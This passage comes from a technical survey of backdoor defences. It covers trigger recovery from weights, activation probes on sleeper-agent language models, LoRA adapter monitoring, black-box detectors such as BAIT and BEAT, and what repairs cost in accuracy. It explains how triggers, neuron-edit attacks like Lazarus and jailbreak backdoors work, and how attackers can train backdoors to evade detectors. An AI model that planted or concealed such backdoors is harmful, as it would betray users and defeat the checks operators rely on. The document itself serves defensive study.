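where μₗ(k) and sₗ(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's raw score across pairs of clean models. Suppose "the" has a raw score of 8.0 in the suspect, and clean models average 7.9 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is only 0.2. If "ledger" scores 3.0, against a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10. The method takes each token's highest z across several early layers, and reports the top token that consists of at least three letters.

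In one of Khilar's tests, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with wrong answers that users suggested. Khilar's method identified "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try phrases containing that word until the behaviour appeared. Across 14 ordinary backdoors in two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top token was part of the real trigger every time. Khilar also tested three backdoors with and without the method's comparison with clean models. The method succeeded on all three with the comparison and on none without it.

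The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor, but differences in training can cause false alarms. The original version of the method flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoor in that test.

These results come from models with at most half a billion parameters and a single artificial task, in which 12.5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Other kinds of weight analysis have scaled badly, so success on much larger models is far from certain. The method also doesn't find the parts of the network that produce the backdoor behavior. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%.

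### Finding edited neurons

An attacker can also write a backdoor directly into a few neurons. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, an attack that edits fewer than ten neurons that are normally almost inactive. These neurons respond to a trigger, such as a change of date, and make an AI agent output the attacker's command. There is no poisoned training data for the model to memorise, so a scanner that depends on leaked examples would probably miss the backdoor.

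The edits are easier to see in the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes throughout a model, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few sets of weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify these anomalies when asked to inspect the weights. According to Pogorelec's account, reliable detection requires comparing the model with the unmodified original. The account gives no detection rate for the agents.

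A defender who has the original weights can do a basic check by subtracting them from the suspect model's weights and looking for a few unusually large differences. The defender needs to know exactly which model the suspect one came from and have a trustworthy copy of it. The comparison will not reveal a backdoor that the developer planted in the original.

### Watching activations while the model runs

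Another approach is to wait for a trigger to arrive and detect its effect inside the model. In 2024, Anthropic researchers showed that a very simple detector, a linear probe, could do this for the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They recorded the model's internal state h for pairs of contrasting texts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether it was doing something dangerous. Averaging each side gives a direction

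w = average h for "yes" − average h for "no"

The probe then computes w · h for each new prompt and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. Building the probe requires no knowledge of the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), such probes reached an AUC above 0.99.

Bullwinkel and colleagues object that these methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender rarely has. This is a serious problem when checking a model before deployment, because the probe has nothing to detect until a trigger appears. It matters less when monitoring a model in use, since the attacker has to supply the trigger to benefit from the backdoor. However, the test models had deliberately planted backdoors, and a different model or a backdoor trained to evade the probe might not produce the same signal.

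A good detector also doesn't necessarily show how to switch the backdoor off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. This agrees with the steering experiments by Harabor and colleagues.

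LoRAScan is a more recent monitor for downloaded LoRA adapters. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, assume that the defender trusts the base model but not the adapter. Their method watches the output of the adapter's first matrix, A, at each place where the adapter connects to the model. For a prompt x, let M be the largest activation at any token and ā the average across tokens. The score at that place is

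s(x) = M · log(1 + M / ā)

The score is high when only a few tokens cause a strong response. With a peak of 4 and an average of 1, it is 6.4. If the whole prompt causes a strong response and the average is 3.5, the same peak gives a score of only 3.0.

The defender runs 40 ordinary prompts through the model and selects the 5% of connection points whose scores vary least, since an unusual spike is easiest to see there. The method converts the score at each selected point to standard deviations from its clean average, and then averages these values to get S(x). It rejects a prompt if

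S(x) > median + 4.45 · MAD

where the median and MAD come from the clean prompts. This is the same kind of outlier test as in Neural Cleanse, but with a threshold of 3 rather than 2, since 4.45 is about 3 × 1.4826.

Across 75 adapters with five kinds of attack, LoRAScan rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts and accepted 96.6% of clean ones. The detection rate depended heavily on which connection points it monitored. Monitoring all of them caught 81% of triggered prompts, and monitoring a random 5% caught 55%.

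The false-alarm rate of 3.4% is well above the roughly 0.1% that the threshold would give if clean scores followed a normal distribution. It could also be a problem in practice. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, then in a million prompts LoRAScan would catch about 98 of the 100 triggered ones but also reject about 34,000 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 350 would be real. The operator could raise the threshold, at the risk of missing more triggers.

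LoRAScan needs access to the adapter's internal activations, so a company that serves a model through an API can run LoRAScan on customers' prompts, but the customers cannot.

### What a clean verdict is worth

A positive result is most convincing when the detector recovers a trigger, because anyone with the model can add that trigger to ordinary inputs and see how the model responds. Trigger inversion and Microsoft's scanner can provide this evidence. A classifier that uses weight statistics gives only a probability, so the defender may want to search for the trigger afterward.

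A clean result is harder to confirm than a positive one. Adaptive attackers can defeat several of these methods, sometimes without weakening the backdoor, and some backdoors provably cannot be found by any efficient test. The defender usually doesn't know which kind of attacker they face.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 downloadable models have backdoors, and a scanner catches 88% of them with no false alarms. Twelve trojaned models remain among the 9,912 that pass, so a clean verdict lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.12%. If all 100 attackers had designed their backdoors to evade the scanner, every model would pass and the risk would still be 1%. The user would see the same clean verdict in both cases.

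## Detection by someone who can only send queries

The methods available to a defender with black-box access depend on how much information each answer contains.

The most informative interfaces return a probability for every possible output, which means ten numbers for a CIFAR-10 classifier or 32,000 per token for Llama-2. The defender can then see effects too small to change the label. For example, if a candidate patch raises the probability of "truck" from 1% to 3%, the defender knows the search is going in the right direction. Some language-model services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. These can still reveal an unusually likely continuation, but they are not enough to compare two complete distributions.

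Other services return only text or a label. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a defender can send the same prompt many times and count the answers. If the model refuses in 30 answers out of 100, its refusal rate is about 30%, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. An image classifier normally gives the same label every time, so the defender has to alter the input and see whether the label changes.

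The table shows the least information that each of the main methods needs.

| The interface returns | Methods that check a model | Methods that check an input |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | B3D, MNTD, BProm | STRIP |
| Probabilities for tokens | BAIT | |
| Text only | | BEAT |
| A label only | AEVA | SCALE-UP, STEP |

### Searching for a trigger without gradients

B3D carries out much the same search as Neural Cleanse, but estimates gradients from the model's output probabilities. The defender starts with a candidate patch z, makes N slightly different versions of it by adding random changes εᵢ, and stamps each version on clean images. If L is the resulting loss for the suspected target label, the estimated gradient is

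(1 / Nσ) · Σ L(z + σεᵢ) · εᵢ

where σ sets the size of the changes. Moving the patch against this gradient brings it closer to the versions that worked best. Each estimate takes many queries, whereas someone with the weights gets an exact gradient from a single pass through the network. B3D also inherits the assumption that the trigger is a patch. According to *Prompting the Unseen*, it is mainly effective for triggers of that kind, so a backdoor that responds to a slight warping of the whole image could escape it.

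This search is very difficult with labels alone. At the start, almost no random patch changes any label, so all the versions look equally bad. Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, solve the problem by replacing the patch with a change μ that the defender adds to the image. For each clean image x and each possible target y, AEVA looks for the μ that minimises

L(f(x + μ), y) + λ · ‖μ‖₁

The second term favours changes that are small overall. If the network has a backdoor with target y, altering the pixels where the trigger normally appears is a very efficient way to produce that label. The change then has a sharp peak at those pixels, while for other labels it tends to be spread across the image.

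To estimate the gradient, the defender first mixes x with a real image of class y until the label is on the verge of changing. Near this boundary, even tiny random changes uᵢ push the label one way or the other. With sᵢ = +1 if the label is y, sᵢ = −1 if it is not, and s̄ for the average of these values, the estimate is

(1/N) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄) · uᵢ

Suppose the defender tries four changes, and only the first two give the label "truck". If these changes altered one pixel by +1, +1, −1 and −1 small steps, the estimate for that pixel is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1, so brightening it moves the image towards "truck". If they altered another pixel by +1, −1, +1 and −1, its estimate is (1 − 1 − 1 + 1) / 4 = 0, which gives no evidence that the pixel matters. AEVA uses 200 random changes for each estimate.

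The peak from a single image is an unreliable signal. In a test on CIFAR-10, about 47% of the peaks for a backdoor's target label fell within the range for ordinary labels. AEVA therefore takes the highest peak from a group of images. If the peaks are independent, the chance that all six peaks from a group of six images fall within the ordinary range is 0.47⁶, or about 1%. AEVA then adds up these highest peaks over the classes the images come from and applies Neural Cleanse's outlier test with a stricter threshold of 4.

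AEVA needs 40 clean images per class and a very large number of queries. The published algorithm runs a separate search for each pairing of a possible target class with an image from another class. For CIFAR-10 that is 10 × 9 × 40 = 3,600 searches, so making just one gradient estimate per search takes 720,000 queries in total. The number of searches grows roughly with the square of the number of classes.

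AEVA detects trojaned models nearly as well as white-box methods do. Guo, Li and Liu tested it on 240 trojaned and 240 clean models for each of three datasets, and counted a trojaned model as detected only if AEVA flagged the correct target label and no other.

| Dataset | Trojaned models detected | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 96.7% | 99.2% |

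For the BadNets patch attack, AEVA had an AUC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.98 and 0.96 for Neural Cleanse.

AEVA depends on a concentrated trigger and a small number of target labels. Large triggers flatten the peak. On Tiny ImageNet's 64 × 64 images, AEVA's accuracy was at least 72% for patches smaller than 14 × 14 pixels, but it could not identify the target for larger ones. If many labels are targets, none stands out in the outlier test, a problem Neural Cleanse shares.

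A trigger that is a faint pattern over the whole image also has no peak, but a simpler test may detect it. When Guo, Li and Liu added very slight random noise to ordinary images, networks backdoored with such a trigger misclassified 68% of them on average, compared with 0.2% for networks trained on clean data. A defender could run this test using only the labels the network returns.

### Comparing the suspect with models of known status

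A defender who receives full output probabilities can train a classifier to recognise trojaned models from them, much as some TrojAI teams did with weights. In MNTD, the defender first trains many "shadow" models, some clean and some with various backdoors. The defender sends the same set of inputs to every shadow model and joins each model's output probabilities into one long list. The classifier then learns to distinguish the lists of clean models from those of trojaned ones. Once it is trained, checking a suspect model takes only one query for each input in the set.

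*Prompting the Unseen* reports that MNTD, using 256 shadow models, reaches an AUC of 0.92 for BadNets and 0.955 for a blended trigger on CIFAR-10. MNTD relies on the shadow models' backdoors being varied enough to resemble the attacker's. A new kind of trigger could change the suspect model's answers in a way that is absent from the classifier's training data.

BProm, the method that *Prompting the Unseen* proposes, needs far fewer shadow models because it tests how easily a network adapts to a different task. This uses visual prompting, in which a defender gives an unchanged classifier a new task by placing a specially optimised border around each image. BProm works in four steps:

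1. Train ten clean and ten trojaned shadow models on a small trusted dataset, such as 1,000 images from the CIFAR-10 test set.
2. Take images from another dataset, shrink them, and optimise a border for each shadow model so that the model sorts them into their own classes.
3. Optimise a border for the suspect model as well, by trying variations and comparing its output probabilities.
4. Send a set of bordered images to every model, train a classifier on the shadow models' probabilities, and apply it to the suspect's.

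The third step probably uses most of the queries to the suspect model, since the defender has to try each candidate border on real images. The last step needs only one query per image.

The method works because a backdoor distorts how a network divides its feature space. A small change can make the network classify any image as a "truck", so the region for "truck" has to border the regions for all the other classes, which makes it harder to fit a new task onto the feature space. When the poisoning rate for a blended trigger on CIFAR-10 rose from 5% to 20%, accuracy on the new task fell from 53% to 40%.

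BProm averaged an AUC of 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on German traffic signs across eight kinds of attack, using shadow models that contained only BadNets backdoors. But in a separate CIFAR-10 test in the same paper, its AUC for the blended trigger was only 0.61 at a 5% poisoning rate and 0.93 at 10%, while the main results give 1.00 for the same kind of attack at 0.3%. The paper's averages for Tiny ImageNet also differ between the text (0.90 and 0.91) and the table (0.98 and 0.99). The near-perfect scores therefore need independent confirmation.

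BProm has trouble with all-to-all backdoors, which shift every class to a different one, such as "cat" to "deer" and "deer" to "dog". These backdoors have no single target region that must border all the others. BProm also did less well against two clean-label attacks, probably because keeping the labels correct distorts the feature space less.

### Recovering the attacker's output from a language model

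Language models have too many possible outputs for a scanner to check each one as a possible target. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which won TrojAI's language-model round, instead tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible start of the target. It is designed for backdoors that always produce the same text.

Let the attacker's output be the tokens a₁, a₂, …, aₘ. On a poisoned example, training raises each of the probabilities

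P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, x ⊕ trigger)

Only the trigger indicates that the first token should be a₁. Each later token can also be predicted from the output before it, and because the same text follows every time, that output becomes a strong predictor by itself. If the defender supplies a₁ after an ordinary prompt, the model therefore tends to continue with a₂, a₃ and so on, even without the trigger. Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of this, under certain assumptions about the training.

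Suppose a backdoor makes a model write "Click" followed by a malicious link. A clean model that has just written "Click" will continue differently after a question about national parks than after one about children's meals. The trojaned model is likely to give the same link in both cases.

BAIT needs only 20 ordinary prompts and no knowledge of the trigger or target. It takes each token v in the vocabulary, adds it to every prompt xᵢ, and calculates the average probability of each possible next token w:

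q(w) = (1/20) · Σ P(w | xᵢ, v)

Suppose there are only three prompts. After a harmless starting token, the most likely next word might have probabilities of 0.40, 0.02 and 0.01 because it suits only the first prompt. These average 0.14, so the scan discards this start. After "Click", the first token of the link might have probabilities of 0.97, 0.94 and 0.95. These average 0.95, so the scan adds that token and looks for the next one. When the best continuation is uncertain, BAIT follows several candidates at once, because an average over a few prompts can rank the wrong token first.

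The scan flags the model if it finds a sequence in which each token is very likely given the ones before it. Trying every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary as a starting token with each of 20 prompts takes 640,000 next-token predictions, but most starting tokens need no further work.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, including three closed models, with six types of attack. It had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that they adapted from other settings. BAIT needs only token probabilities, whereas most methods that search for a trigger by optimisation need white-box access. It relies on a behaviour that Wang, Zhang and colleagues also observed and call "sequence lock", in which a trojaned model writes its target text with abnormally high and consistent confidence.

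BAIT is poorly suited to backdoors whose output depends on the prompt. With a jailbreak backdoor, the answer varies with the user's request, so there is no common text to recover. BAIT could also miss a backdoor that inserts insecure code, because the same flaw can be written in many ways.

### Mixing inputs: STRIP

Input-level detectors do not need to search for the trigger, but any alarm they raise on a clean model is false. *Prompting the Unseen* therefore recommends checking the model first, and checking individual inputs only if the defender finds a backdoor and has to use the model anyway.

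STRIP blends each incoming image with several clean ones. A picture of a frog blended with a ship, a dog and a car should give uncertain and varying answers. If the frog picture carries a strong trigger for "truck", the answer is likely to remain "truck" in every blend. With x̃ᵢ for the i-th of N blends and p_c for the probability of class c, STRIP calculates the average entropy

H(x) = −(1/N) · Σᵢ Σ_c p_c(x̃ᵢ) · log₂ p_c(x̃ᵢ)

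and rejects the input if H(x) is below a threshold. A blend that the network classifies as "frog" or "ship" with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. One that it classifies as "truck" with 98% probability, and as one other class with 2%, has an entropy of only 0.14 bits. The defender can set the threshold from clean images, for example at a level that only 5% of them fall below.

STRIP typically uses about ten blends per input, each of which requires an extra query. It also needs a few clean images and the model's full output probabilities. It assumes that the trigger still works when it is half-transparent and over a different picture. This is often true of a bold patch but not of a slight warping, which blending can hide. STRIP can also fail for a trigger that works only on images of one class, because a blended image no longer clearly belongs to that class. *MetaBackdoor* (2026)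 found a similar weakness for language-model backdoors triggered by the length of the input. STRIP often had little signal on these backdoors, and BAIT found nothing.

### Scaling pixel values: SCALE-UP

SCALE-UP needs neither probabilities nor clean images. The defender multiplies all the pixel values in an image by several factors and counts how often the label stays the same. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and any result above 1 becomes 1, so the image gets brighter until much of it is white. The score is

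SPC(x) = (1/|S|) · Σ 𝟙[ C(n · x) = C(x) ]

The sum is over the factors n in the set S, C(x) is the label for image x, and 𝟙 is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. Guo and colleagues suggest the factors 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, so each input needs five extra queries. The defender rejects the image if SPC is above a threshold T.

The next table shows an invented example with T = 0.7.

| Image | Original label | ×3 | ×5 | ×7 | ×9 | ×11 | SPC | Decision |
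|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog with a trigger | truck | truck | truck | truck | truck | truck | 1.0 | Reject |
| Ordinary frog | frog | frog | frog | bird | airplane | airplane | 0.4 | Accept |
| Ordinary airplane in a pale sky | airplane | airplane | airplane | airplane | airplane | ship | 0.8 | Reject |

The third decision is a false alarm. Mostly white images may get the label "airplane" whatever they originally showed, so real airplanes score high. Raising T to 0.8 would fix this case, because an image is rejected only if its score exceeds T. But five copies allow only six possible scores, so the defender would then reject only images whose label never changed. A second version of SCALE-UP uses about 100 clean images per class to adjust for the typical score of the predicted class. This raised the average AUC on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 0.928 to 0.933.

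Guo and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for why triggered images keep their labels when scaled. They prove that a simplified model keeps predicting the target label for these images as the number of poisoned examples approaches the number of clean ones. Their experiments used poisoning rates of 10% or less, so the proof supports their explanation but does not fully account for the results.

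They compared the simpler version of SCALE-UP with STRIP on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUC for separating triggered images from clean ones.

| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Patch that can vary in position and appearance | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Clean-label patch | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Clean-label pattern over the whole image | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Slight warping | 0.48 | 0.92 |
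| Faint pattern that differs between images | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Patch that works on only one class | 0.62 | 0.97 |

STRIP was no better than guessing on two of these triggers, while SCALE-UP detected both well. But SCALE-UP's own designers made this comparison, and the method scored lower in later tests by others.

SCALE-UP assumes that a trigger keeps its effect as the image brightens. Multiplying by 3 turns every pixel value above one third of the maximum into pure white, so a pattern made of two pale greys becomes a blank square. If the backdoor depends on the difference between the greys, the label will change and the method will treat the image as clean. The method can also fail on simple tasks such as reading handwritten digits or traffic signs, since a network may classify brightened ordinary images as consistently as poisoned ones. It may miss a weak backdoor too, because it relies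 on the network having learned its poisoned examples very thoroughly.

An attacker who knows about SCALE-UP can train the backdoor to fail under scaling. Guo and colleagues did this by adding a third term to the usual training loss:

Σ L(f(n · x′ⱼ; θ), yⱼ)

where x′ⱼ is a triggered image and yⱼ is its correct label. The network then assigns the target label to the original triggered image but the correct label to its scaled copies. This lowered the AUC to 0.47, which is no better than guessing. However, the backdoor became fragile, and a small amount of random noise greatly reduced its attack success rate. A defender who also adds noise to inputs could therefore stop this particular attack, though a more careful attacker might train the backdoor to withstand noise as well.

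### Speech models: STEP

The speech version of SCALE-UP changes the volume of a recording. It often fails because many speech models adjust each recording to a standard volume before processing it, which cancels the change. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *STEP* that SCALE-UP had an AUC of 0.50 on a speaker-recognition model that makes this adjustment. The AUC was above 0.98 on a speaker-verification system without it.

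STEP combines two tests that need only the model's predicted labels. The first mixes the recording with other people's speech, as STRIP does with images, and flags it if the label is too stable. The second applies distortions that should not matter to a good speech model, such as background noise, room echo or a slight change of speed, and flags the recording if the label changes too easily. This second test catches triggers that are easily disrupted. For example, if a backdoor responds to the echo of a particular room, adding a different echo may switch it off and change the label.

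The defender makes 15 mixed copies of each recording, five at each of three mixing levels, and 11 distorted copies. This takes 26 queries in addition to the original one. The mixed copies give three numbers, the share of labels that changed at each level, and the distorted copies give 11 yes-or-no results. Two anomaly detectors, which the defender trains on clean recordings from the same model, turn these results into scores between 0 and 1. The final score is

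s = (1 − β) · s_distorted + β · s_mixed

where β gives more weight to whichever score varies less on clean recordings.

An ordinary recording might change label in 20%, 60% and 100% of its mixed copies as the mixing gets stronger, and in one of its 11 distorted copies. A recording with a loud fixed tone as its trigger might never change label when mixed, which makes the second score high. A recording with a room-echo trigger might behave fairly normally when mixed but change label in nine of the 11 distorted copies, which makes the first score high.

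The next table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of triggered recordings the detector misses equals the share of clean recordings it wrongly rejects.

| Trigger | STRIP | STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Ultrasonic tone | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Natural sound | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Altered sound spectrum | 14.5% | 8.5% |
| Musical effect | 19.0% | 8.1% |
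| Emotional tone of voice | 29.7% | 6.8% |
| Echo of a particular room | 30.2% | 7.5% |
| Average | 13.5% | 4.5% |

On average, STEP has a true positive rate of 95.5% at a false positive rate of 4.5%. These figures are slightly optimistic because finding the balanced threshold requires examples with the trigger, and a real operator would have to set it from clean recordings alone. STEP was less accurate on two other kinds of network that recognise spoken commands, with equal error rates of 10.6% and 11.7%.

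Both tests are necessary. With mixing alone, AUC was 0.57 for emotional tone and 0.58 for room echo, and with distortion alone it was 0.90 for the fixed tone. To evade both, an attacker would need a trigger that survives the distortions but stops working when the defender mixes in other speech. Wang and colleagues argue that these requirements conflict, since a trigger that survives distortion also tends to dominate a mixture. They did not test an attack designed to meet both requirements.

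### Language-model inputs: BEAT

*Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAT for jailbreak backdoors, which have no fixed text for BAIT to find. The harmful answers differ from one request to the next, but the refusals they replace are all similar. BEAT therefore checks whether an input stops the model from refusing a different harmful request.

The defender chooses a probe p, a harmful request that the model consistently refuses. For each new input x, the defender sends p followed by x. The model usually still refuses if x is an ordinary prompt or a harmful prompt without a trigger, but it becomes much more likely to comply with the probe if x contains the trigger.

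Since the interface returns only text, the defender samples K answers to the probe alone and K answers to the probe followed by x. The first few words are enough, because refusals usually begin in a recognisable way. Another language model converts each answer Y into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. BEAT then calculates the earth mover's distance between the two sets of answers:

D = min Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ · d(Yᵢ, Y′ⱼ)

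Here d is the difference in meaning between two answers, and fᵢⱼ is the amount of answer Yᵢ matched with answer Y′ⱼ. The amounts for each answer must add up to 1/K. The minimum is over all ways of matching the two sets. BEAT rejects the input if D is above a threshold.

Suppose K is 4, two refusals differ by 0.1, and a refusal differs from a helpful answer by 0.9. The model refuses the probe all four times when the probe is sent alone. If it also refuses all four times when an ordinary input is attached, D is 0.1. If a triggered input is attached and the model refuses once and complies three times, D is (0.1 + 3 × 0.9) / 4 = 0.7. The defender can reuse the answers to the probe alone, so each new input takes K extra queries.

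Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, with backdoors planted by eight attacks on different stages of training. The average AUC was above 0.996. BEAT also detected ordinary jailbreak prompts with an average AUC above 0.96, since a phrase that makes a model comply with many harmful requests acts much like a trigger.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) independently tested BEAT on five other model configurations and got very different results. BEAT did no better than chance on four of them. The fifth, Llama-3B-Instruct, showed a detectable signal, but the true positive rate was only 2% at a false positive rate of 5%. Rejecting 5% of inputs at random would have caught 5% of the triggered ones.

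Part of the explanation is that some of these were base models, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. BEAT relies on a refusal that the trigger can remove, and Yi and colleagues select their probes for this reason. On the base models, attaching an ordinary input changed the answers more than attaching a triggered one. The lack of refusal training does not explain the poor result on Llama-3B-Instruct, so the original scores may not carry over to smaller models. BEAT is also unlikely to detect backdoors unrelated to refusals, such as those that insert insecure code or praise a political candidate.

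Chain-of-Scrutiny, another text-only defence, does not depend on refusals. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes how the defender checks the model's reasoning against its answer and treats a contradiction as a sign of a backdoor. This suits triggers that force a wrong answer to a question the model could otherwise solve. An attacker could try to evade it by including false reasoning in the poisoned examples, so that the model also justifies the wrong answer.

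## What each defence costs

A defence can require extra computation or trusted clean data, reduce accuracy on clean inputs, raise false alarms, or add delay. The main drawback of poison suppression is the computation needed for a full training run. Model repair takes much less computation, but it needs trusted data and usually lowers accuracy. Detection leaves the model unchanged, so its main drawbacks are extra queries and false alarms.

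| Family | Computation | Trusted clean data | Clean accuracy | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison suppression | A full training run | Often none | Usually some loss | None | Longer training |
| Model repair | A small part of a training run | Usually a few per cent of the training set | Often the largest cost | Only if a detector decides when to repair | Once, before use |
| Detection, model-level | One scan, sometimes with many queries | Often a small set | No loss | Good models rejected | Once, before use |
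| Detection, input-level | Often extra queries for every input | Some methods, to set a threshold | No loss on accepted inputs | Ordinary inputs rejected | On every input |

For a developer who is about to train a model anyway, poison suppression only adds work to that run. P2P's altered copies, for example, make fine-tuning take roughly 20% to 30% longer. Someone who already has a trained model would have to do a whole new run. Repairing the model takes far less computation than that. With 2,500 trusted images, or 5% of CIFAR-10, 100 epochs of fine-tuning process 250,000 images, compared with 5 million for 100 epochs on the full dataset.

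### Measuring lost accuracy with a clean twin

Researchers usually measure how much a repair harms a model by comparing the poisoned model's accuracy on clean inputs before and after the repair. The change in accuracy combines the effect of removing the backdoor with the damage that the same procedure would do to any model. A user who repairs every downloaded model as a precaution needs to know that damage separately, since most of those models are probably clean.

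Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, separate the two by applying the same defence to a clean twin of the poisoned model. The twin has the same design, training recipe and random seed, but it trains on the original images instead of the poisoned ones. The accuracy that the twin loses is the tare, a word for the weight of an empty container. If P and T are the clean accuracies of the poisoned model and its twin, and P′ and T′ are their accuracies after the defence, then

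reported cost = P − P′

tare = T − T′

interaction = (P − P′) − (T − T′)

When a defence is tested on a poisoned model, the reported drop in accuracy on clean inputs is the drop it would cause in a matching model without the backdoor, plus any further drop that occurs because the model is poisoned.

Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) is a repair method that, like I-BAU, trains a model to resist harmful changes to its inputs. On CIFAR-10 with the BadNets patch, SAU lowered the poisoned model's average accuracy from 91.64% to 90.25%, a reported cost of 1.39 points. It lowered the twin's accuracy from 93.71% to 91.01%, a tare of 2.70 points. The interaction is 1.39 − 2.70 = −1.31. The reported cost is therefore about half the accuracy that a clean model loses under SAU.

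The poisoned model started about two points below its twin, so it had less accuracy to lose, and it still finished 0.76 points below. The negative interaction therefore does not mean that removing the backdoor improved the model. Xu and colleagues conclude that their measurements cannot separate the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor from the effect of the lower start.

They tested eight defences from BackdoorBench this way, repeating the whole process with 11 random seeds. The table gives the average results in percentage points.

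| Defence | Reported cost | Tare | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| ABL | 9.39 | 33.2 | −23.8 |

Seven of the eight defences lowered the twin's score by between 0.13 and 5.70 points. The smallest of these losses, or tares, is uncertain because BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero. The twins' training data therefore included ten poisoned images, too few to implant a working backdoor. With no poisoned images, the tare for fine-tuning was 0.07 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. ANP's tare is probably too low because BackdoorBench chooses the pruning threshold by measuring attack success with the real trigger, which a defender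 would not have. With a rule that did not use the trigger, ANP's tare rose to 6.44 points.

If a model has a backdoor with probability p, the expected cost of repairing it is

(1 − p) · tare + p · reported cost

Fine-tuning and SAU have similar reported costs, but at p = 1% their expected costs are 0.14 and 2.69 points respectively. The better choice can also depend on p. Fine-pruning has a lower reported cost than NAD, but NAD has the lower expected cost when p is below about 24%. This reversal may not apply to other attacks, since Xu and colleagues repeated the test on two others and found no reliable reversals.

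A defence with few drawbacks is also of little use if the backdoor survives. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD together removed the backdoor in only 1 of 69 attempts against four other attacks, including one that uses a faint overlay.

### When there is nothing to remove

ABL did by far the most damage to clean twins, destroying 41 of 50 across seven attacks. In a clean dataset, every example that ABL unlearns is a good one. *Trap and Replace* (2022) gives the same explanation for why ABL harms clean accuracy when trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10.

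This conflicts with the original ABL experiments, in which accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 fell by less than one point. Differences in the implementation or its settings may explain the gap. Defenders don't know whether their data is clean, so they can't choose gentler settings for clean data. *Trap and Replace* therefore recommends using the same settings for clean and poisoned data.

Neural Cleanse avoids most unnecessary damage by repairing a model only if its detector finds a backdoor. In a separate set of tests by Xu and colleagues, the detector flagged all 14 poisoned models, and repair lowered their scores by 0.78 points on average. But the detector also flagged 4 of the 14 clean counterparts, and repair lowered their scores by 2.8 to 3.7 points each.

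When Xu and colleagues forced the repair on every clean twin, the average loss was 3.40 percentage points. A poisoned model has a small trigger to find and unlearn, but in a clean model the search finds only a large, diffuse pattern, and teaching the network to ignore it does more harm. With a false-alarm rate of 4 in 14, the expected loss for a clean model is about 4/14 × 3.4, or one percentage point.

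### How some repairs appeared to raise accuracy

In some published results, repair seems to make a model more accurate. Xu and colleagues traced many of these gains to the learning rate schedule in BackdoorBench. The learning rate controls the size of each change to the weights, and developers normally reduce it during training so that the weights can settle.

For three of its 16 attacks, BackdoorBench shortened training from between 600 and 1,000 epochs to 100 but kept the original learning-rate schedule. The first reduction was due at epoch 100, so it never took effect, and the models were left undertrained. Fine-tuning them on clean data then produced a net gain in accuracy.

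Xu and colleagues confirmed this by swapping only the schedules of BadNets and WaNet, an attack that slightly warps each image. The table shows the average tare for fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD. A negative tare means the defence raised the twin's accuracy.

| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before the defence | Average tare |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, original setting | Never falls | 91.50% | −1.84 |
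| WaNet, swapped | Falls gradually | 94.18% | 0.78 |
| BadNets, original setting | Falls gradually | 93.71% | 0.50 |
| BadNets, swapped | Never falls | 91.09% | −2.08 |

The sign of the tare followed the schedule in both attacks. Since the twins had no working backdoor, removing one cannot explain the gains.

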